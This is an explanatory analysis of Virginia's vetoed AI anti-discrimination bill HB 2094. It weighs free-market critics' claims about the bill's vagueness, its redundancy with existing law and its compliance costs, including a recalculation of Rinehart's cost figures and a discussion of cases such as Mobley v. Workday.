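# Free-market think-tank critiques of Virginia's vetoed AI bill, HB 2094

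## What HB 2094 required and who opposed it

Virginia House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was meant to keep companies from discriminating unlawfully when they use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a home, a job or medical care. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2025. The General Assembly passed it in February, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. It would have been the second broad state law of its kind, after one that Colorado enacted in 2024. Trade associations and consumer groups opposed it for opposite reasons. Free-market policy researchers also opposed it, chiefly Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), though not all of them wrote about this bill in particular.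 The debate extended well beyond Virginia because more than a dozen other states had similar bills pending.

### Which decisions the bill covered

The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025) is the enrolled text of HB 2094, the version that both chambers passed and sent to the governor. It targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact disfavouring people on a protected ground such as race, age, sex, religion or disability. The word "impact" brings in disparate impact, under which a policy can count as discrimination if it has unequal and unjustified effects on a protected group, without proof that anyone intended them.

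The duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, those specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in making them. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer got one of nine things: release from prison or court supervision, education, access to employment, financial or lending services, health care, housing, insurance, marital status, or legal services. A "substantial factor" was, roughly, an AI output that settled the matter without meaningful human consideration.

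Suppose an online lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm and rejects every applicant who scores below a cutoff, without a loan officer reviewing the file. Under HB 2094, the software firm would be the developer, which builds or substantially modifies the system, and the lender would be the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. The applicant would be a "consumer" only if she lived in Virginia and was borrowing for her household rather than for her shop. The definition of "consumer" also excluded people acting in an employment context, even though the bill's list of covered decisions included "access to employment." The law firm Ogletree Deakins read the two provisions together as ostensibly covering job applicants.

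### What the developer and the lender had to do

Before the software firm could sell the model, it had to make a set of documents available to the lender. These had to cover:

- the model's intended uses, its known limitations and any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination;
- how the firm had evaluated the model before sale, and what it had done to reduce those risks;
- what the outputs are, how the lender should and should not use them, and how to monitor them.

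The information had to be full enough for the lender to write an impact assessment of its own. If the firm later made a deliberate change that created a new material risk of discrimination, it had 90 days to update the documents. It did not have to reveal trade secrets. Beyond the paperwork, the firm owed a general duty of reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. (A separate clause, of no concern to a credit-scorer, required developers of high-risk generative systems to make synthetic images, audio and video identifiable.)

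The lender owed the same duty of care but had more requirements to meet. It needed a risk management policy setting out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find, reduce and document discrimination risks, and a programme to carry out that policy. It also had to complete an impact assessment before first using the model and again before relying on any significant update. The assessment recorded the model's purpose, categories of input data, outputs, performance metrics, validity and reliability analysis, discrimination risks and safeguards. The lender had to keep those records, including the raw data behind the performance tests, for at least three years after it stopped using the model.

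The lender also had to tell the applicant, no later than when it used the model, that it was using an AI system and for what decision. It had to explain in plain language which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them, why they are relevant to the loan and what part humans play. It had to send the decision without undue delay. If it refused the loan based on personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly, such as a credit-bureau file, it had to give her the principal reasons, including how far the model contributed and where the data came from. She could then correct errors in the data and appeal, with human review where technically reasonable and practicable. If the lender refused her solely because of the answers she had typed into its form, the bill would have given her no right to reasons or an appeal.

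Two presumptions softened these requirements. One was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If the state sued a firm that had met the listed duties, the court would presume that the firm had been careful unless the state proved otherwise. *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a comparison of the bill with the Colorado law by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, calls the equivalent Colorado clause "a bit circular". Virginia's drafting had the same defect, because a firm had to comply with the whole section to earn the presumption, and that section included the duty of care itself.

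The second presumption had more practical value. A system counted as meeting the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency; to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation; or to another recognised framework. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that companies could have complied with most of the bill's main requirements by following industry standards. The lender would probably still have owed each applicant the notice and the appeal, which have no obvious counterpart in a risk framework.

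### Enforcement and exemptions

No agency had to approve the model before the software firm sold it or the lender used it, and neither firm had to file its documents with the state unless the attorney general was investigating. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The penalty was up to $1,000 for a violation and between $1,000 and $10,000 for a wilful one, plus legal costs. Each violation counted separately, but the act gave no rule for counting them, so sending one defective notice to 500 applicants might have cost the lender $1,000 or $500,000.

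Before suing, the attorney general had to consult the firm on whether it could fix the violation, and could then allow it 45 days to do so, considering factors such as the firm's size and the likelihood of public injury. A firm had a defence if it found its own violation, fixed it within 45 days, reported the fix and otherwise complied. Individuals could not sue under the act but could still bring claims under other laws. The duties would have begun on 1 July 2026.

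HB 2094 treated banks, credit unions, savings institutions and mortgage lenders as compliant if they answered to a regulator under any published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI. It treated their affiliates and service providers the same way. The bill exempted insurers under state supervision, telehealth services, health care providers using AI recommendations that a clinician must act to implement, and systems that a federal agency had approved. It also listed 19 kinds of technology that were never high-risk, from spreadsheets and spam filters to autonomous vehicles, and excluded systems intended only for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Governments did not count as "persons", so a parole board would not have been a deployer, even though parole comes first on the bill's list of consequential decisions.

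Some of the act's general exemptions were very loose. Under one, nothing in the act could restrict a firm's ability to "provide a product or service specifically requested by a consumer", and a loan fits that description. Our online lender could have tried this argument, but it might well have lost, because it would have carried the burden of proof and the court would have had to construe exemptions narrowly. CSIS identified two nearby exemptions as possible loopholes, one for public-health actions and one for internal operations that a consumer would reasonably expect.

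### From Colorado's law to the final text

HB 2094 was modelled on Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. As first enacted, the Colorado law placed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI and required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. It also entitled consumers to notices, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. Shook, Hardy & Bacon found Virginia's version narrower on most points. Colorado's law covered decisions about the cost and terms of a service as well as its denial, and it applied even when an AI output only assisted in the decision. Companies had to publish details on their websites and tell the attorney general when they discovered discrimination, and they faced penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But Colorado exempted qualifying small businesses from the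 risk policy, impact assessment and website disclosure, while Virginia had no such exemption. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado has since replaced these rules with a more procedural regime. State bills modelled on the 2024 law are still usually called "Colorado-style".

HB 2094 was originally closer to Colorado's law than the enrolled bill was, and in some respects it went further than Colorado's. The text the General Assembly printed in January also regulated "integrators", firms that build someone else's AI system into a software application, and "distributors", firms other than the developer that put a system on the market. Integrators had to adopt an acceptable use policy and tell deployers whose AI system the application contained. Distributors had to withdraw, disable or recall any system they had reason to think non-compliant. The January text also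 covered cost and terms, so it would have applied to a lender that used a score to set an interest rate, whereas the enrolled bill covered only the decision to grant or refuse the loan. The early exemption for banks was also much stricter, since it applied only if their regulators imposed requirements at least as stringent as the bill's.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The January text gave developers documentation duties but no general duty of care. It also let a deployer's size and the cost of its risk management programme count in judging whether the programme was reasonable, and the final text dropped both. A House committee substitute of 27 January removed distributors from the bill but made the deployer's presumption of care depend on bias and governance audits by an independent third party. The full House rejected that substitute a week later in favour of another committee's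 version, and the enrolled bill contains no audit requirement.

HB 2094 passed by thin margins. The Virginia Public Access Project's bill history, *HB2094* (2025), records a House vote of 51 to 47 on 4 February, a Senate vote of 21 to 19 on 19 February and a House vote of 52 to 46 the next day to accept the Senate's changes. The bill passed along party lines, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April.

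Maldonado said the bill was meant to ensure that no one could use AI to discriminate against Virginians in areas such as housing, health care and education. Maldonado argued that legislators had waited too long to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Maldonado also presented the bill as a compromise. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that Maldonado told a Senate committee that the work had taken over a year and that every stakeholder had won and lost something. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia gave this claim some support by telling the committee that they backed the amended version. Maldonado was open to further changes before the 2026 start date and, expecting a veto, promised to bring the bill back.

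### The critics and what each produced

Thierer wrote most directly about the bill. He lives in Virginia and is a senior fellow at R Street, a research organisation whose stated mission is to promote free markets and limited, effective government. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, told a House subcommittee on 27 January that the bill copied European regulation, relied on ambiguous terms and would burden small firms with paperwork. He objected mainly that it regulated ex ante, imposing duties before any harm occurs. He preferred ex post enforcement, which punishes or compensates harm afterwards, under existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Parts of the testimony do not match the final bill. He objected to the term "distributors", which the committee's substitute removed the same day, and he warned of a "highly politicized permitting process",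 though neither the January text nor the enrolled one required a permit.

On 20 February, the day the House gave its final approval, Thierer and his colleague Robert Melvin asked Youngkin to veto the bill. Their letter (R Street Institute, 2025) repeated the main objections and added that the bill conflicted with the Trump administration's new AI policy. After the veto, the R Street Institute published a commentary urging Congress to adopt a national framework in place of the "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state AI laws that one company must obey at once. The strongest form of that remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter.

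Ball was a research fellow at Mercatus, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, but he made his case in his own newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball (2025) treated HB 2094 as one of a dozen similar state bills and set passages from it beside the European Union's AI Act to show what the bill had borrowed. The post appeared on 13 February, but the impact-assessment list it quotes has seven items, as in the January text, while the list in the enrolled bill has eight. Ball also wrongly stated that Virginia's bill would let anyone sue, when both the introduced and enrolled versions rule out private suits.

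Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, examined official cost estimates for California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), published five days before the veto. The article does not mention HB 2094 or Virginia, so its figures apply to the bill only by analogy. Neither AEI nor Mercatus appears to have published anything on the bill, and R Street was the only one of the three institutions to take a formal position on it.

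Smaller market-oriented groups also opposed the bill. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, wrote to Youngkin on 28 February proposing an alternative modelled on a Utah law, under which a state "learning laboratory" studies AI and lets start-ups test products under relaxed rules. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), a press release of 29 January, warned of heavy compliance costs and cited the House substitute, whose audit provision never became part of the bill. Americans for Prosperity, a national advocacy network, and the Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, belong to the same free-market camp.

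Trade bodies made overlapping arguments, but their members would have paid for compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on 19 February, saying no one had properly analysed the effect on smaller businesses. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, also opposed the bill. NetChoice is another such trade body.

Consumer advocates thought the bill did too little. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) records that EPIC had testified against it, partly because companies could decide for themselves that their systems weren't covered. According to Pluribus News, Consumer Reports appeared to welcome the veto and urged legislators to pursue a stronger bill next time.

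## Whether the bill's standards were vague and existing law was enough

Thierer and Ball both argued that companies could not tell what Colorado-style bills required of them, and that the bills were unnecessary because discrimination by AI was already illegal. The two claims are linked, because even a little confusion about new duties is hard to justify unless existing law misses much of the harm.

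### What counted as a "substantial factor"

The vagueness argument starts from the bill's requirement that a company write its risk policy and impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The company would have needed to know in advance whether its system was high-risk, which depended on terms Thierer called "remarkably ambiguous", including "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk". A company unsure what these terms meant would have had to do paperwork it might not owe or give up software it was probably free to use.

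Two of these terms were clearer than Thierer suggested, and most of the difficulty lay in the third, "substantial factor". "High-risk" added little uncertainty of its own because the bill defined it mainly through the other two terms. "Consequential decision" came with a closed list of nine subjects. Its loosest phrase, about effects "similarly significant" to legal ones, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, according to CSIS. Thierer thinks that law did great damage, but lawyers had at least worked with the phrase before.

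In the text that the Virginia General Assembly passed, an AI output was a substantial factor in a decision if it could alter the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. (The enrolled text refers to a factor that "uses the principal basis", which makes no sense. The January text has "is the principal basis", so this looks like a drafting error.) A company used an output as the principal basis if it made the decision without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention "or" meaningful consideration by a human.

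The bill did not apply every time AI influenced a decision. If a loan officer reads the applicant's file, considers the model's score and then refuses the loan, the score may have influenced her, but it was not the principal basis for her decision. When Ball warned that advocates were pushing for broader definitions, the January text of Virginia's bill already contained this narrow test.

But the word "or" made the test ambiguous. Suppose the loan officer glances at each score for two seconds and clicks "confirm". That takes the company outside the bill if any human involvement is enough, but not if the officer must give the case meaningful consideration. Ordinary grammar favours the lenient reading, since someone who leaves home without a hat or a coat has neither. However, courts would have had to construe the bill's consumer protections broadly, which favours the strict reading. A court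 couldn't settle the question by choosing the reading that gives every word a purpose, because a human who gives a case meaningful consideration is necessarily involved in it, so half of the definition is redundant either way. The drafters had warning of this problem because, as Ball notes, advocates had criticised New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, Local Law 144, for letting employers escape it with a cursory human review.

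### The employer who filters résumés with ChatGPT

Ball's best example, in Hyperdimensional, was an employer who uses ChatGPT to filter résumés. A person makes the final choice, but ChatGPT is "structuring the information environment" for that person. Ball was unsure whether this made ChatGPT a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

Suppose the employer receives 400 applications, ChatGPT selects 20, and a manager reads those 20 carefully and hires one person. The company rejects the other 380 applicants without anyone opening their résumés. If the only decision was whom to hire, the bill did not apply because a human made it, but if each rejection was also a decision, ChatGPT's output determined 380 of them. The bill's wording supports treating each rejection as a separate decision, since it refers to the "denial to any consumer" of access to employment and to a recommendation "concerning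 a consumer", which both describe the individual applicant rather than the vacancy.

The employer's best answer would have been the exclusion for systems intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment". A program that copies each applicant's qualifications into a table fits that description, because a human still has to assess everyone in the table. The filter is much harder to call preparatory for the 380 applicants, since no assessment followed. A court would probably have agreed, but the bill gave no examples and didn't assign any agency to write the "associated regulations" it mentioned.

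The use of ChatGPT makes the case even harder to decide. The bill covered only systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions, and it did not specify whose intention counted. The law firm Alston & Bird concluded that a system might not be high-risk if its developer did not intend a high-risk use, even if a deployer put it to one. That could exempt ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose product. The bill also excluded technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids discriminatory or unlawful content. ChatGPT arguably fits that description however an employer uses it. An employer might therefore have owed the 380 applicants a notice and a duty of care if it bought a dedicated screening product, but not if it pasted their résumés into a chatbot. Ball was right that a business owner could not have worked this out by reading the bill.

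In his other example, an employer promotes a vacancy on social media, and the platform's algorithms show it mainly to young people, or to white and Asian men. The enrolled bill very probably did not cover this, because the platform built its advertising system to place adverts, not to decide who gets a job, and people who never see the advert can still apply.

### Whether job applicants were "consumers"

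All of this assumes that the bill covered hiring, but it may not have, because it excluded people acting in an employment context. Law firms disagreed about the effect of this exclusion. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) read it as exempting employers that use AI. Ogletree Deakins reasoned that people looking for work act for themselves and not for a business, so they remain consumers. Once hired, they might no longer be consumers, so an employer could perhaps have used AI to score their performance without owing them anything under the bill.

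Ogletree's reading fits the text better. Under WilmerHale's reading, the words "access to employment" in the list of covered decisions would have had almost no effect. The General Assembly's January text listed "employment", and later versions changed this to "access to employment", which makes sense if legislators wanted to keep hiring and drop decisions about existing staff. Another clause exempted AI systems acquired for the federal government, except high-risk ones used for decisions "concerning employment or housing". The mention of employment there would be pointless if the bill never covered employment. Still, the bill's critics have a point about clarity, because experienced law firms could not agree on whether it applied to hiring.

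### EPIC's opposite complaint

EPIC worried that the same definitions would cover too little. It and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators on 16 February 2025. In the letter, EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), they asked the senators to close loopholes in "high-risk" and "substantial factor", extend the bill to workers, drop the presumptions of reasonable care and let people sue. They also objected that a company could refuse an appeal by deciding that it was not in the consumer's "best interest", and could withhold trade secrets even from the attorney general. After the bill passed, EPIC added that the bill only required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and did not prohibit it.

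EPIC overstated parts of its criticism. It complained that the bill regulated only systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" consequential decisions, but omitted the next words, which extended the bill to systems intended to be a substantial factor in those decisions. It also wrote that companies could avoid liability for discriminating by meeting the documentation requirements. That was roughly true of liability under the act, but the bill preserved existing causes of action, so a company that met those requirements could still have lost a civil rights suit.

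EPIC's main point, that each company could decide for itself whether the bill covered it, was stronger. EPIC says that companies in New York City used similar discretion to avoid complying with Local Law 144. If so, a cautious company would have read the bill's vague definitions broadly and done the paperwork, while a less scrupulous one would have read them narrowly and done nothing. Ball and EPIC could therefore both have been right, since the same wording can burden honest companies and leave consumers unprotected.

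### Misreadings of the bill

Some of the critics' complaints had no basis in the bill's text. Thierer, for example, described a permitting process in which companies would have to wait while "new government technology bureaucrats" interpreted the bill's terms, but no version required a permit. The closest thing to official approval was an audit provision in the General Assembly's committee substitute, which required the attorney general to publish a list of qualified auditors. Under that version, a company could still have lawfully used an unaudited system, though without the presumption of reasonable care. The state fiscal analysis that Thierer cited projected a need for only three new staff, two lawyers and an investigator.

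Thierer also objected to "amorphous language about only releasing products that are 'in the public interest'". No version of HB 2094 had such a rule. The January text, the substitute and the enrolled bill use the phrase only to exempt companies from duties, for example when they carry out supervised scientific research or take certain public-health actions. Thierer was describing laws "like the E.U.'s AI Act and HB 2094", so he may have had another law in mind, but he was speaking to legislators who were considering HB 2094.

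Ball's mistake about private lawsuits mattered more because it was part of his argument that American versions could be worse than the European Union's. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill against an employer unsure about the 380 applicants. The applicants could not have sued under it themselves.

### The case for relying on existing law

Thierer also argued that Virginia did not need the bill. Civil rights and consumer protection laws already forbid discrimination in areas such as employment and housing, whatever tools a company uses, and officials can enforce those laws once harm occurs. He added that the harms that worried the bill's supporters were speculative because companies had not yet widely deployed the technology. If all this is right, duties that apply before any harm occurs would mostly just add costs.

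The claim that AI discrimination is already illegal is largely correct. HB 2094 itself defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the bill's target as "(already unlawful) discrimination". FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don't have to be*, an article by a free-speech group that opposed the bill, cites guidance from attorneys general in California, New Jersey, Oregon and Massachusetts on how existing state laws apply to AI. Ball accurately wrote that the novelty of these bills lay in trying to stop discrimination before it happens, so the real disagreement is about whether enforcement afterwards works.

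Thierer's proposed alternatives did little to settle that. He sensibly recommended amending existing laws where they failed to cover algorithms, but neither of the Virginia bills he cited dealt with discrimination. HB 2411 would have let the state's consumer lawyers set up programmes against AI fraud and abuse. HB 2554 would have required labels on AI-generated content, much as a clause of HB 2094 would have. FIRE cited a better example, a Utah law that stops a company from escaping liability by blaming its generative AI for the violation. A similar clause would stop an employer from using its software as an excuse, but it would not help an applicant find out that the software existed.

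Thierer also favoured Utah's "sandbox", part of the same law that ALEC Action cited as a model. Officials could learn a good deal from it about how AI systems behave, but companies join voluntarily, and those with the most biased software have little reason to. HB 2094 was compatible with this approach in any case, since it exempted systems that companies were only testing in a sandbox under government oversight.

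### How common the harm is

Ball doubted that algorithmic discrimination was serious enough to justify the bills' costs. He cited a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by flawed facial recognition. Police or prosecutors had dropped the charges in every case. The survey may have missed other false arrests. Ball guessed that AI makes fewer such errors than humans, but acknowledged that he knew of no study comparing them.

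Ball's other example was a system that hospitals used to recommend care. It had learned from data in which less money was spent on black patients, so it recommended less care for them. He called this poor design but did not think it justified regulation on the scale of the EU's AI Act.

Neither example has much to do with HB 2094. The bill did not cover arrests or government bodies, and it would probably have exempted the hospital system, because a clinician had to act on its recommendations. The debate needed an estimate of how often AI wrongly turns people down for jobs, loans or homes, but Ball, Thierer and EPIC did not offer one in their writing on these bills.

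The hospital case does suggest why such estimates are scarce. No patient could have detected the bias from her own treatment, because it appears only when someone compares many patients. Job applicants have the same problem. They cannot sue over a decision they don't know an AI system made, and even those who know cannot see how the other 399 applicants fared. In a pending California case, according to HR Dive (2026), applicants allege that the company Eightfold AI built reports ranking them by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent.

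This is the best reply to the existing-law argument, and it supports the bill's notice requirement more than its other paperwork. Ball expected companies to find many problems through testing and courts to handle the rest after deployment, but courts hear only the cases that someone brings. A notice would have told all 400 applicants that AI was screening them, but not why 380 of them failed. The employer would have owed reasons and an appeal only if it relied on personal data from elsewhere, and these applicants had supplied their own résumés. The impact assessment would have stayed in the employer's files, although a plaintiff suing under another law might have been able to obtain it.

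### Enforcement since the veto

Thierer reassured the subcommittee that Virginia's attorney general could work with federal agencies on AI harms. Less than three months later, on 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, ordering those agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as possible. Disparate impact claims don't require proof of intent. Companies rarely set out to build biased AI software, so a plaintiff who must prove intent will usually lose.

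Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025) reports that an internal memo at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, ordered staff to close every charge based solely on disparate impact. Complainants got letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. The agency's new enforcement plan of June 2026 gives such claims the lowest possible priority, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is also close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring and has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

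Other agencies followed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that ended disparate-impact claims under the main federal law on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026. Two days later, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026), the Education Department announced that it was rescinding several of its own disparate-impact rules.

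The doctrine has survived. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, notes that Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and considers it increasingly crucial for AI hiring cases. It also remains in force under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). But victims must now bring more of the cases themselves, even though they know the least about how the software treated them.

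*Mobley v. Workday* is the best test so far of whether they can. Derek Mobley says screening software made by Workday, a human-resources technology company, kept him from getting more than 100 jobs. He alleges that it blocked him before employers considered him, which would put him among the 380 (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had met only a lenient standard.

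In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. None of these rulings binds federal courts in Virginia, which is in a different circuit. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that a further decision in June let claims under California law proceed and accepted that Workday could be directly liable as the employers' agent. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The court has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

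The case supports Thierer and Ball up to a point. Courts are applying old statutes to new software, and even to its vendor, without a law like HB 2094. But the case is slow, and it shows how little plaintiffs can learn about the software. In March, Lin dismissed one applicant's disability claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated on that basis. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, and the claim survived in June. Documents like those HB 2094 would have required might have given them a firmer basis for the claim.

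HB 2094 would have only partly replaced the federal enforcement that has disappeared. It would have given Virginia's attorney general new powers to investigate hiring software just as the EEOC was losing interest, but only where the software's effects were "unlawful", as defined by other laws. Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies* explains that in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion arguing for a much narrower reading of disparate impact in employment law. If courts adopt that reading, fewer biased systems will count as unlawful, so a law worded like HB 2094 would cover fewer of them.

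## What compliance would cost and what it would do to innovation

HB 2094 would have required the same paperwork from companies whether or not their software was biased. The critics argued that this paperwork would cost too much, that small firms would struggle most to pay for it and that Virginia would lose technology business. Thierer told the House subcommittee that no state agency had studied what the bill would cost Virginia's businesses. The critics mostly relied on estimates made for other laws, and several of those estimates are much weaker than they look.

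### The 17% figure from Europe

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the state bills closely resemble the EU's AI Act, so estimates of the Act's compliance costs give a "ballpark" for the cost of complying with the bills. According to Ball, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had estimated that the Act could add as much as 17% to a company's spending on AI, though 5–15% of overall AI spending was more normal. He thought that even costs at the low end would make the bills among the most significant technology laws passed in the US in his lifetime.

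CEPS did arrive at 17%, in a late 2020 study for the European Commission, but Ball misread what the figure covers. Mueller had already misread it in a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gives a total that he seems to have reached by applying the 17% to all AI investment. CEPS soon published a rebuttal. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. A company with a high-risk system would pay the full 17% only if it met none of the Act's requirements already. A company that routinely checks its models for accuracy would pay less.

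The 5–15% range is the share of AI systems that the Commission expected to be high-risk, not a cost. If those systems take the same share of spending, the Act would add at most 1.7% to overall AI spending on CEPS's assumption, and between about 0.9% and 2.6% across the Commission's range. Ball's low end is therefore about twice the highest figure that these sources support. These figures are averages, though, and an online lender that spends its whole AI budget on one credit-scoring model could still face an increase of nearly 17%.

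Some Europeans thought the official figures were too low. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that they assumed a wage of €32 an hour, when AI developers and compliance staff cost far more. Mueller defended his total in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) by saying that it included the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a developer must have in place to show that it follows the rules. CEPS put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing, plus €71,400 a year. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system. Mueller also said that the main disagreement was over how many AI systems would count as high-risk.

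Ball's point is reasonable, because CEPS made its estimate before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had one narrow purpose. If employers and lenders now use general-purpose models for high-risk decisions, the 10% assumption could be too low. The cost to the companies that build such models looks small by comparison. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model, under rules the European Parliament was then proposing, but does not cover the cost to employers and lenders.

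### How closely the bill resembled the AI Act

Even a correct cost estimate for the AI Act would apply to HB 2094 only if the two required similar work. CSIS compared them and concluded that Virginia had mostly borrowed definitions and concepts. The closest match, which Ball quoted side by side, is a list of four conditions under which a system does not count as high-risk. Those exceptions lower the cost of compliance, so the similarity is poor evidence that HB 2094 would have been expensive.

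The duties had much less in common. The AI Act runs to almost 90,000 words and the bill to about 6,000. The Act regulates products as well as organisations, so a company that builds ten high-risk systems must ensure that each one keeps logs and meets standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. The bill would have regulated only organisations, but the same company would still have had to document all ten systems for its customers. CSIS counts nine requirements for each system and ten more for its developer under the Act, and two for developers under the Virginia bill.

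For companies that only use AI, the EU's Act and Virginia's bill were more alike. CSIS counts four obligations for deployers under the Act and three under the bill, which would also have given consumers a right to appeal that the Act does not. The bill's definition of AI was broader because it left out the European definition's phrase about autonomy and adaptiveness, and CSIS warns that this could have covered decades-old software. Ball's analogy therefore works better for the lender than for the firm that sold it the model. But the 17% figure largely reflects work that the EU assigns to developers, so it is of little use for estimating the lender's own compliance costs.

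### Rinehart's sums for California

Rinehart started from an official assessment of new rules under California's main privacy law. Two of the rules resemble parts of HB 2094. One requires companies to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. The other requires them to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, and to let them opt out.

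California's economists estimated that the risk assessments would take each company 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, a rate that combines the wages of clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per company. The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 companies under the privacy law would have to do the work, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of them. If half did, 26,163 companies would spend a total of $177 million. The average of the three scenarios is about $207 million, and the economists assumed that each later year would cost 15–30% of that, or $31 million to $62 million.

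The cost estimate for the automated-decision rule uses the same method. At $91.14 an hour, 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time would cost each company $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

Rinehart objected to the averaging, arguing that if a rule might apply to every company, the headline figure should be calculated as if it does. He also pointed out that small firms often hire outsiders, and that a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour would raise the cost of a risk assessment to $17,760. Both changes are sensible ways to find an upper limit. He then added up ten years of costs, discounting future costs by 2% a year to convert them into today's money.

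The ten-year totals do not follow from the inputs. A first year of $207 million and nine more at $31 million to $62 million cannot add up to $4 billion, with or without discounting. The same gap appears wherever the article gives enough detail to redo the sum:

| Rule and companies covered | First year | Each later year | Ten-year total from these inputs | Total in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
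| Risk assessments, average of three scenarios | $207 million | $31–62 million | $0.45–0.7 billion | $4–7 billion |
| Risk assessments, all companies | $354 million | $53–106 million | $0.8–1.2 billion | $8–12 billion |
| Automated decisions, average of three scenarios | $835 million | $125–250 million | $1.8–2.9 billion | $18–28 billion |

Each published total is about ten times too high. Rinehart's description of his method doesn't explain the error, but a misplaced decimal point would. His most extreme figure, $210 billion for the automated-decision rule at market wages, looks inflated to the same degree. The corrected sums are still large, and his comparisons between scenarios still hold because the error affects them all equally. But anyone who quotes his totals as evidence of what Colorado-style bills cost is probably overstating that cost tenfold.

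Rinehart also asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400–580 hours, several times the official estimate of 120, while ChatGPT gave 90–250. Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs", but this is true only of later years. ChatGPT's estimate of 80–300 hours for the automated-decision rule is mostly below the official range.

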